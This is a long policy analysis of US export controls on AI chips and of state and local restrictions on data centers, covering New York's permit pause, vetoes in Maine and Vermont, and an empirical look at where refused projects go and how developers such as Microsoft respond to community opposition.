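The United States restricts sales of advanced AI processors to China, and smugglers evade the rules with shell companies, false paperwork and buyers in third countries. Export-control law has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act's citizen suit, so a private person can't sue a smuggler for breaking it. People can report what they see to the Commerce Department or a journalist. A warehouse worker, freight broker or server salesperson may notice that a customer has no data center, or that somebody has replaced the labels on a shipment.

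In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and the company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia processors, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 processors, which would fit on one cargo plane.

On the same day, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips in the case, to approved customers in China if the US government got 25% of the sales. The president can therefore quickly loosen the rules that a whistleblower can help enforce.

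Reporters have found larger flows. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's processors had reached China in three months despite the controls. Such stories can push officials to investigate, but they affect who gets the chips much more than how many exist, because a processor kept from a smuggler's customer will usually go to another buyer.

A reward might persuade more insiders to come forward. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. It proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their tips, much as the US securities regulator already does for tips about fraud.

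Civil fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the sale. A $160 million scheme could therefore bring a fine of up to $320 million and a reward of $32 million to $96 million. But the government has to collect the fine before it pays the reward, and a shell company may have no money left. These rewards would work best against large server makers and distributors, which can pay the fines and have many employees who might notice something wrong.

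## Can a state do what a town cannot, and who can overrule them?

States can do little more than towns about chips, but they have far more power over the buildings that house them. A developer that one township refuses can look for land in the next. A statewide rule covers both, along with rural counties that have no zoning. But the rule stops at the state line, which can be close. xAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis but put its turbines in Mississippi, under a different regulator. After New York paused data center permits, Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) advised companies to consider whether to adjust their "facility locations."

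In some places only the state can act. Hood County, Texas, twice rejected a moratorium in February 2026 after a state senator warned that counties had no legal authority to adopt one, according to The Texas Tribune. Hill County adopted one in May and rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million.

### New York's pause

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more. The votes were 44–16 and 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. On July 14 she instead issued Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide pause, which covers sites that use or could use 50 MW or more.

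The order relies on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires agencies to study a project's significant environmental effects before approving it. Hochul told the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, to prepare a single study of data centers as a group, covering energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Until that study is final, the Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside data center applications for any permit that involves official judgment. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline.

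Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) lists the exemptions from the pause: facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and any application that was complete by July 14. Developers can still get routine approvals, such as coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. Davis Polk suggested that clients consider shrinking a project below 50 MW. Splitting it into neighboring buildings would not avoid the pause, because the order counts adjoining sites as one.

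The order doesn't cover local permits either, so a town can be stricter than the state. In Orangetown, DataBank wanted to add 15 MW to a data center that would stay under 50 MW in total, and its lawyer said the order didn't apply. The town's planning board then voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review (Rockland County Business Journal, 2026).

In May, New York's grid operator had nearly 12 GW of data center requests in its queue, though AEP Ohio's experience suggests that many were speculative. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the development stopped by the order at $10 billion. At Epoch AI's typical costs, that would buy about 230 MW of server capacity if it includes the servers, or about 700 MW if it covers only the buildings and their equipment. Either is less than a tenth of the queue. None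 of the six largest AI sites in the first section's table is in New York, so the order mainly affects what companies might have built there later.

Business groups said the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who had backed the legislature's bill, called the order "a step in the right direction" (*Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*). The bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). No court challenge to the order appears to have surfaced. If the study takes the expected year, the pause will last until about the summer of 2027.

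### Vetoes in Maine and Vermont

Maine nearly became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped permits for data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. In her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a single project in the town of Jay.

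Jay, Maine, lost its paper mill in 2023, and with it an estimated 22% of its tax base. Town officials had worked for two years on a $550 million data center for the site, which Governor Mills said would bring at least 100 permanent jobs. The project already had a contract and several permits. Nearly all Democratic legislators voted for the moratorium bill, but its supporters were well short of the two-thirds needed to override Mills's veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

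A statewide moratorium covers places that want a project as well as places that don't, and in Maine one place that wanted a project was enough to defeat the moratorium. A single town's moratorium doesn't have this problem, and Maine towns have since voted for their own pauses.

Vermont's legislature also passed a moratorium, which the governor vetoed, according to ION Analytics (2026). By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Georgia could be next, because Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race there in November after campaigning for a statewide pause.

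### Texas pauses until after the election

A pause in Texas matters much more to AI companies than one in New York. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development." By the following summer, rural voters were angry about data centers and Abbott was running for reelection. On August 3, 2026, he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid and froze approvals until it was done. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that this could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

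On September 21 Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The environmental agency's automated filing system kept approving some construction permits, which the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed in October. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications.

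Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information on community impacts, and permits resumed. One of the first went to a gas plant of about 750 MW for SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center project at Starbase, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. The operator had received answers from 433 of 465 projects, but regulators are issuing permits before the public can see its findings, which it won't publish until December 10.

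| Measure | Size covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maine's bill | over 20 MW | Governor vetoed it on April 24 |
| New York's bill | 20 MW or more | Awaiting the governor in September |
| New York's order | 50 MW or more | In force until the state finishes its study |
| Texas's order on environmental permits | projects under audit | Lasted about eight weeks |

Abbott could start and stop the Texas pause by letter, without a vote. Hinojosa will be able to do the same after taking office on January 19. She has promised a moratorium on new permits until legislators pass protections, though after winning she told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas. A law would last longer but take more time, because bills that pass in the spring generally won't take effect until September 2027.

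### How a state takes local power away

The US Constitution doesn't guarantee towns and counties any powers, so a state legislature that can give them zoning authority can usually take it away. West Virginia did this for data centers in 2025 with HB 2014. Once the state certifies a "high impact data center," West Virginia Code's *§5B-2-21B* exempts it from local zoning, noise, lighting and land-use rules. The exemption also covers building permits, inspections and code enforcement, according to the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025).

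The state also keeps most of the property tax from these projects, according to the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025). That weakens the usual argument for accepting a data center, which is that the community living beside it gets the tax revenue, as in Loudoun County, Virginia.

The law is already affecting a dispute near the Tucker County towns of Thomas and Davis. A Virginia firm proposes a data center and a power plant there that could eventually span 10,000 acres, according to Conservation West Virginia, which opposes the project. Residents can still contest state permits, including the air permit for a gas plant, but a vote by their county commission can't stop the development.

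Texas didn't need a new law to end Hill County's moratorium in 2026, because it had never clearly given counties the power to adopt one. The Regulatory Review describes other states that limit towns' power without removing it, by making them process applications faster or narrowing the grounds on which they can refuse.

Some legislatures have instead preserved local control. Florida's 2026 law lets local governments set stricter rules than the state's or reject projects, according to *Florida Passed a Data Center Law on Rates, Water, and Zoning* (Oladimeji, 2026). South Dakota rejected a statewide moratorium and left the decision to local governments, but required large data centers to cover their own costs.

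### What the federal government can do

President Trump criticized New York's pause but can't simply cancel it. His executive orders speed up federal permits and reviews but don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, according to MultiState's *Data Centers*.

The federal government has the most control on land it owns. In July 2025 Trump told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make federal land available for data centers. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. County zoning has little force on such land, but a gas plant there still needs an air permit, usually from the state, and a project that uses grid power still needs a utility. Faster federal permits help less on private farmland, where a data center may need no major federal permit.

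The federal government can also attach conditions to grants. The Supreme Court requires such conditions to be clear, to relate to the purpose of the money, and to leave states a real choice. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to withhold some broadband funds from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. The order mainly targeted laws about AI models. It also called for a bill to override such laws, but said the bill should leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms.

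The Justice Department could sue a state over a pause, which would differ from its intervention in the xAI case, where it tried to end a private lawsuit. A suit against New York would be hard to win under current law because no federal statute gives companies a right to build data centers. The department could argue that the pause burdens interstate commerce, but New York applies the same rule to local and out-of-state developers.

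Congress could create that right by regulating the companies directly and giving them federal permission that overrides state law, though it can't order state officials to issue permits. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell expects the country to keep building data centers whatever happens locally. Bracewell (2026) cites gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for federal intervention.

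The precedents from pipelines and power lines offer developers only limited encouragement. A pipeline company with a federal certificate can override local zoning and take private land. But federal law leaves water-quality approval to the states, and New York used that power in 2016 to block the Constitution gas pipeline. For power lines, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) a limited power to step in when states held up certain projects. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that FERC couldn't approve a line that a state had rejected, and Congress didn't change the law until 2021. FERC issued no permits in the first 20 years it had this power.

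Congress has so far neither paused data center construction nationally nor banned local pauses. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The Senate has also resisted overriding the states, voting 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a measure that would have discouraged them from regulating AI for ten years.

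### Should anyone be able to overrule a town?

People who favor override argue that the whole country benefits from AI while each town considers only its own costs. If every town refuses, the country gets too few data centers even if most people want them somewhere. They also worry about China. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner approvingly quotes Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, who said "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." A refusal can also burden neighbors, who may get the project's noise and traffic without its taxes.

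Opponents answer that the costs fall on particular people, who should have a say. Conservation West Virginia objects that HB 2014 removed the ordinary democratic means of opposing a project. Allen, Bastress and O'Leary (2025), in *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools*, add that it also harms schools. Supporters can reply that state legislators are elected too, and represent the people who would benefit as well as the few who come to a hearing. That is a fair point, but it would be stronger if the state left more of the tax revenue with the county that has to live with the site.

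The consent argument also counts against statewide pauses. A town in New York that wants a large data center can't have one for now, and Maine's bill would have blocked one in Jay. The Washington Examiner piece argues that blanket bans take away communities' bargaining power, and prefers South Dakota's approach. Supporters of a pause reply that a data center approved by one town can raise power bills or draw down an aquifer far beyond the town's borders. Anyone who accepts that reply also accepts that a state may sometimes overrule a town, and still has to argue about when.

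New York's siting office can already set aside a town's rules on large wind and solar farms if it finds them unreasonably burdensome. A similar law for data centers could set minimum distances, noise limits and payments to the host town, and let the state override a town's refusal only if the project met those requirements. Residents would lose their veto but keep enforceable protections, which West Virginia's law doesn't provide at the local level.

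The national-need argument for overriding towns also depends on whether local refusals prevent or seriously delay construction. If the company builds the same capacity in another county, the country loses little by letting the town refuse.

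## When a project is refused, does it disappear or move?

Nobody publishes a record of where refused data centers go next. Most news stories give totals that combine canceled projects with delayed ones, and the most detailed study of local restrictions doesn't track what developers do afterwards. The cases that can be traced suggest that a large company usually has somewhere else to build, often on land it already owns.

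### What the headline totals include

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells its project-by-project data, so the public can't check which projects it counted or how it classified them.

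The $130 billion total for early 2026 combines blocked and delayed projects. A blocked project has lost its site, while a delayed one may open a few months late at full size. An earlier Data Center Watch summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, reported the two separately. Over about two years, opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion. If the split were the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would be blocked. The split has probably changed, but the published total doesn't show whether it has.

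Even a blocked project can come back, as the one in Saline Township did about five weeks after the board refused it.

The dollar figures are also uncertain because they depend on developers' announcements. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the Saline project at $16 billion, but its developer sought a tax exemption for property valued at $43 billion. The lower figure may leave out the servers. At Epoch AI's typical costs, $130 billion would pay for about 3 GW of server capacity if that sum includes the servers, and about 9 GW if it covers only the buildings and their equipment.

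| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | not given | $64 billion |
| 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The periods overlap, and a project that opponents delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next may appear twice, so adding up the rows could count the same project more than once. A few huge projects can also account for much of the value. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch figure of $98 billion for a single quarter of 2025, nearly two thirds of that year's total.

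TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the latest count, for the second quarter of 2026. It reports that the 45 projects made up more than half of the large ones Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. That share may reflect how the group finds projects more than it reflects the industry, because a group that looks for disputes will tend to find disputed projects.

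Energy Central (2026), citing the news site Heatmap, reports that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 25 US projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. Data Center Frontier quotes The Guardian's count of 26 cancellations in December 2025 and January 2026, compared with one in October. The two counts probably use different definitions, and Heatmap's includes only projects that faced local opposition.

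Opposition is rarely the only reason a project is dropped. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250 MW data center after protests and petitions, but it blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data center hate is snowballing* that Data Center Watch itself lists other obstacles, including regulatory compliance and an aging grid.

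### Much smaller estimates

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, compared local moratoria with individual projects. Of roughly 21 GW planned in areas with a moratorium, it expected only about 2.3 GW, at three projects, to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that most of the moratoria don't cover a project's site or permit, or don't overlap with its timeline. For instance, a city's pause doesn't bind a project outside the city limits.

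This contradicts Data Center Watch less than it seems to. SemiAnalysis's audit covered only moratoria and left out the Texas permit pause. If a developer withdrew a project after a hostile meeting in a town that never adopted a moratorium, Data Center Watch would count it but the audit would not.

Some larger figures count projects that could face new rules but that no one has blocked. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia, made after the November elections, that 191 GW of planned capacity "faces new risk," mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is nearly as much as the 194 GW that BloombergNEF projects for all US data centers in 2035, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. Much of the 191 GW would therefore probably never have been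 built, whatever voters did.

In February the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to 11 GW of data center capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, equipment shortages and opposition as reasons. A similar claim, that half of 2026's US capacity would be late or canceled, spread through the financial press that spring. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces it to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, not town council decisions.

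### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Miklian's study offers the best evidence so far on what happens to projects after a local government acts. It combines four public sources, including federal air-permit records and Epoch AI's data, into a list of 2,191 proposed data centers, counting the phases of one campus as one project. It then matches these projects by county to the 603 local restrictions.

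Miklian knew the county and month of the announcement for 898 of the projects. For 110 of them, a government in the county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. The table compares the status of these 110 projects in October 2026 with that of the other 788. It also divides the 110 by whether anyone had recorded local opposition, such as a protest, before the county's first restriction.

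| Status | Early restriction, opposition recorded first (71) | Early restriction, no opposition recorded first (39) | All other projects (788) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 17 (24%) | 1 (3%) | 370 (47%) |
| Canceled | 14 (20%) | 10 (26%) | 71 (9%) |
| Still only announced | 40 (56%) | 28 (72%) | 347 (44%) |

Of the 110 projects with an early restriction, 18 (16%) had started, compared with 47% of the others. This 31-point gap is mostly due to the projects' age. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so they had at most ten months to begin, while many of the other projects had had years.

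To correct for this, Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size. The gap shrank to 7.89 percentage points, or about nine of the 110 projects. The 95% interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are consistent with a sizable effect or none. The estimate stayed negative when Miklian changed the six-month window or gave every project the same follow-up time, but those intervals also included zero.

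Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects that faced an early restriction, or 22%, against 9% of the others. The restriction came before the cancellation in eight of those 24 cases, in the same month in six, and after it in ten. If only the eight count, the share is 7%, slightly below the rate for projects that faced no early restriction.

Some of those eight may not belong there either. For nine of the 24, the recorded date is the date of a report about the cancellation, and the developer may have given up earlier. A council's vote can't have caused a cancellation that came before it, though the hearings might have. A developer who sees a hostile crowd and a draft moratorium may leave without waiting for the vote.

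### Why protest went with more construction

Miklian expected early restrictions to work best where residents had already organized, but found the reverse. After the same adjustments, restricted projects with recorded opposition were 1.35 points less likely to have started than projects without an early restriction. For restricted projects with no recorded opposition, the gap was 20.16 points. The difference between these gaps is unlikely to be due to chance, since its interval runs from 6.67 to 31.12 points.

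Exemptions for pending projects, like Birmingham's, probably explain some of the gap. Opponents may also choose the projects that look most likely to happen. A vague proposal with no customer attracts few protesters, and it probably wouldn't have started within ten months anyway. The gap therefore doesn't show that protest helps developers.

Incomplete records could also explain part of the gap. Counties with no recorded opposition tended to have fewer local news outlets, so both protests and the start of construction may have gone unreported there. The study would then list a project as "announced" after work had begun. Its four sources on opposition also cover places differently, so the split between places with and without opposition depends on which protests those sources recorded.

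Other weaknesses affect the whole comparison:

- A project counts as restricted if any local government in its county acted. Nearly half of the 175 matches between a project and a restriction involve a city's rule, which has no force outside the city.
- The Nebius project in Independence, Missouri, counts as restricted although the city exempted it by name. Leaving it out widens the gap slightly, to 8.76 points, and the interval still includes zero.
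- Of the 18 restricted projects that started, 15 have no recorded start month. Two of the other three began before the restriction.
- Only 15 of the restricted projects have a full year of records.

The first two problems would make restrictions look weaker than they are, because they include projects that no rule affected. More time should help with the last one, but it won't show where the canceled projects went, because the study doesn't link projects that leave one county to projects that appear in another. Doing that would mean matching developers, customers and sizes across counties, which is difficult because developers often use proxy companies.

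### Microsoft in Caledonia, Google in Indianapolis

Two companies named in local fights in 2025 withdrew before the final vote. One was Microsoft, which wanted to build on 244 acres in Caledonia, a village in Racine County, Wisconsin. Residents objected, and in October 2025 the company dropped the site, saying it had listened to the community and would look for another place nearby.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus, one of the largest AI sites in the world, is in Mount Pleasant, the next village south of Caledonia. In January 2026 Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data center buildings. Microsoft already controlled land there and might have expanded anyway, so the approval doesn't prove that the buildings planned for Caledonia moved there. The result was still a clear win for the people of Caledonia, but it changed little for anyone in Racine County worried about the regional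 grid or total computing capacity.

Google's case is harder to trace. The company proposed a data center costing more than $1 billion on 468 acres in Franklin Township, in Indianapolis, and needed the land rezoned. The City-County Council was expected to vote against the rezoning, and at the meeting on September 22, 2025, Google's lawyer said the company was withdrawing, and the crowd cheered.

No later Google site is publicly known to be a replacement. Google was already building a campus in Fort Wayne, in the same state, but had planned it before the withdrawal. Its parent, Alphabet, raised its capital spending from about $52 billion in 2024 to about $91 billion in 2025, mostly for servers and data centers. A company expanding that fast has many sites in preparation at once, so if one fails, it can put more servers in the others without having to move the project elsewhere.

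Developers who build for other companies also work on several sites at once. Cloverleaf Infrastructure had been scouting land around Edwardsville, Illinois, and Data Center Frontier reports that opposition stalled those plans before the company had filed anything. Cloverleaf had also assembled the land in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage is now building for Oracle and OpenAI. So a developer can fail in one state and succeed in another without having moved a project.

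Some refusals leave the project's future open. In San Marcos, Texas, the council voted 5–2 against rezoning about 200 acres for a $1.5 billion campus that could have drawn 2.5 times the city's peak demand. Data Center Frontier calls this "technically a delay," because the developer could still try again there or look elsewhere. Other developers keep pursuing the same site. Beale kept its Tucson site by changing the cooling, and Saline Township's developer sued.

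The companies that left could probably replace their sites more easily than those that stayed. Microsoft had a campus next door, whereas the Saline developer would have had to find another high-voltage line with spare capacity.

### Dublin and Singapore

Pauses abroad have lasted longer than any in the United States, so companies have had more time to adjust. Neither of the two best-known pauses came from a town council.

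Data centers clustered around Dublin because of Ireland's taxes, cool climate and undersea cables, and by 2021 they used about 14% of the country's metered electricity. That November the national energy regulator told EirGrid, the grid operator, to consider local constraints when judging new requests. EirGrid then said it was unlikely to connect any more data centers around Dublin until 2028.

Data centres' electricity use kept rising despite the pause, reaching 22% of Ireland's total in 2024, because developers with existing contracts kept building and filling their halls. The pause limited later projects. In 2022 the Irish press reported that Amazon and Microsoft were moving about €2 billion of planned investment to London, Frankfurt and Madrid. Other developers, like many in the United States, asked for gas connections so they could generate their own power.

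In 2022 South Dublin County Council voted to ban new data centers in its development plan, but the national government overruled it. In 2024 the council refused Google permission for another data center there, partly because the grid lacked capacity, which gave it a reason it could defend.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the Dublin pause with conditions. New data centers anywhere in Ireland must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and must cover most of the electricity they use with new renewable power. Companies that left because of the pause can now come back, but at a higher cost.

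Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019 because they were using scarce land and about 7% of its electricity. When it began accepting applications again, it ran a competition based on efficiency and economic value. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW in all to four winners, among them Microsoft and a group that included TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The next year it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

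Much of the new building went across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia, which is close enough to serve Singapore's customers. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 and well over 1 GW in 2024, counting sites under construction or planned. Singapore had taken decades to reach about 1.4 GW.

The pause can't explain all of that growth. Johor had cheap land and power, and Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips wanted somewhere to rent them. But the case shows that a small country's refusal may have little effect on regional supply if a willing neighbor is a short drive away. Johor has since become less welcoming. By late 2024 a state committee had turned down nearly a third of the applications it had reviewed, and a year later the state stopped approving the types of data center that use the most water.

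Singapore did gain from its pause, because it now chooses which companies may build and requires their buildings to be efficient. It could set these terms because it already had a large industry and companies badly wanted to be there. If a rural county adopts a pause in the hope of attracting better offers, the companies may not come back.

### Why the threat to leave can backfire

Miklian starts from an older theory about why companies tend to win these negotiations. The political scientist Paul Peterson argued in 1981 that businesses can move and cities can't. A city depends on its tax base, so it has to compete for investment, and a company can win concessions by threatening to build elsewhere. The sociologist Harvey Molotch had described in 1976 how local landowners, developers and officials form a "growth machine", since they all gain when someone builds, while the costs fall on everybody.

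Suppose a company can build a data center in either of two towns, but the second would cost it $20 million more because that site needs a longer power line. The first town wants the data center for its taxes. It can demand up to $20 million in payments, because beyond that the company would do better to build in the second town. If the two sites were equally good, the town could demand nothing, because the company could threaten to leave over any payment.

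Now suppose the first town's voters want no data center at all. The company can't pressure them by threatening to leave, because that is what they want. It can offer them money for their consent, but only up to the same $20 million, after which the second town is cheaper. So a company's ability to move easily weakens a town that wants its money but helps a town that wants to keep it out.

A refusal also affects a company less when it can easily move. The $20 million cost of leaving is minor for a project worth billions. Leaving a site with a rare power connection might delay the company by a year or two. Residents there could do more to slow it down, but the company also has more reason to sue or to continue under a different plan.

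The reversed version of the theory fits data centers unusually well. They bring few permanent jobs for their size, so most residents lose little if one goes elsewhere. Miklian cites research on fracking in New York, where residents were more likely to win a local ban if they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners expected income from gas leases. A data center pays a few landowners very well and exposes the neighbors to noise and construction traffic.

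Officials may still want the revenue, but the theory depends on whether they fear losing it more than losing office. In Matthews, North Carolina, a data center would have funded half the city's budget, the kind of dependence Peterson had in mind. But the emails and calls ran "999 to one against," according to Mayor John Higdon, and the developers pulled the project from an October 2025 agenda after he told them they faced unanimous defeat. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who voted for it "would no longer be in office." The near-total defeat of data centers on the November 2026 ballot will have made other officials consider the same risk.

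The reversal doesn't help residents who would accept a data center with a quieter design and higher payments. They are in the same position as Peterson's city, because the company can answer their demands by leaving. The reversal also doesn't help the next town, which may be poorer and more willing to say yes, or anyone after construction. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a host government gains power once a foreign company has sunk its money into a place. States have this kind of power when a data center replaces its servers, and a town can have it too if it has kept some legal authority to make demands.

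### Will there be enough other places?

A company can relocate a refused project only if another place will accept it. Restrictions are spreading even to places with no project to refuse. Of the 445 counties with a restriction in Miklian's data, 256 had no recorded project. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium. Independence County, Arkansas, paused data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists both among several similar cases.

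Opposition groups may help spread these rules. Miklian found that a county ordinarily has about a 1 in 900 chance of adopting its first restriction in any month. In the three months after a neighboring county with the same opposition group acted, adoptions came in 5 of 54 county-months, or about 1 in 11. But that is only five adoptions, and the estimate's interval included zero once Miklian accounted for state and month. Neighboring counties often have similar politics and hear the same news, so they might have acted without the shared group.

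Most of the country is still open to new projects. The 445 counties with restrictions are about 14% of the total, and many of those restrictions cover a single city or last only a few months. Builders also shift between the largest markets. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia in construction in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the real estate firm CBRE (described in Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). Atlanta may have gained more from its available electricity than from opposition in Virginia, and there is now plenty of opposition in Georgia too.

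Most of the projects that opponents are fighting now would come online in 2028 if they are built on time. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November. They expect another 62.2 GW nationally in 2028, and builders haven't started most of it. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that the bank expects about 5 GW to slip into 2029.

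## What have companies changed in response to local pressure?

In response to local opposition, Google waited in Luxembourg, Microsoft left Caledonia, and Beale Infrastructure changed its cooling design near Tucson. Smaller developers can also sell their sites. Levy (2026) reports in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* that some developers who fear losing a zoning fight are considering a sale once they have secured a power source, which would leave the buyer to deal with the neighbors.

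The choice depends largely on what a delay would cost.

### The price of a delay

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States and estimates that it would be worth about $10 billion over its life.

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
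| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Doubling the price of electricity | $441 million |

The model assumes that the company earns $10 an hour from each Nvidia GB200 unit, that the units are in use 70% of the time, and that the site runs for 12 years and still has some value afterwards. At full capacity it would earn nearly $200 million a month. A delay mostly postpones that revenue, along with many of the costs, so a one-year delay costs far less than a year's revenue.

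A 100 MW site that loses $500 million a year loses about $42 million a month on average. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a 1 GW site would lose about $420 million a month, or $14 million a day.

Real losses could be higher or lower. Large campuses open in stages, so a dispute may hold up only one building. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a delayed project may have little money invested before then. But a company that trains its own models may also get its next model later and could lose customers as a result.

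The table below converts some concessions into days of delay at a 1 GW site. The sites themselves vary in size.

| Concession | Sum | Equivalent delay at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| One-time payments in Saline Township's settlement | up to $14 million | 1 day |
| Microsoft's water and sewer works near Leesburg, Virginia | over $25 million | 2 days |
| Infrastructure for the Port Washington campus | $175 million | under 2 weeks |
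| Amazon's five-year program for all its data center communities | over $1 billion | about 2.4 months |

A company that expects a dispute to last more than a few weeks usually saves money if it can pay to end it. But many residents want the project gone and won't take money. A company also has to consider that the next town will ask for whatever this one got.

Concessions that use up power can cost a company much more than payments. In the invented example for Project Blue, air cooling left about 8% less power for the computers. Under Carnegie's model, the loss would be roughly $800 million per 100 MW, more than a year's delay would cost. A company that could buy more electricity for the site would lose far less.

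### Microsoft's filing and its community plan

In an October 2025 filing, Microsoft told investors that "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" might delay its infrastructure. The company thought local opposition was worth reporting, but the filing doesn't show how worried it was, because companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

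Three months later the company published Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). It promised to:

- ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers
- stop asking towns to lower its property taxes
- return more water to each district than it uses there, and publish its water use by region
- pay for local job training and nonprofits

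Microsoft also wrote that zoning laws "rightly put decision-making authority closest to those elected to serve local communities," though its allies in some statehouses want to take that authority away.

Microsoft's plan covers data centers that the company builds, owns and operates, but it doesn't clearly apply to the large amount of capacity the company rents from others. The plan's tax promise doesn't cover state sales-tax exemptions, which are often worth more than local abatements.

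There is some evidence that Microsoft has followed the plan. It turned down tax abatements in St. Joseph County, Indiana, and it supports a special Wisconsin rate that would charge very large customers the cost of serving them. State commissions can enforce the electricity part of the plan once they write it into a rate. The public has to rely on Microsoft's own reports to check most of the rest.

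### The electricity-cost pledge

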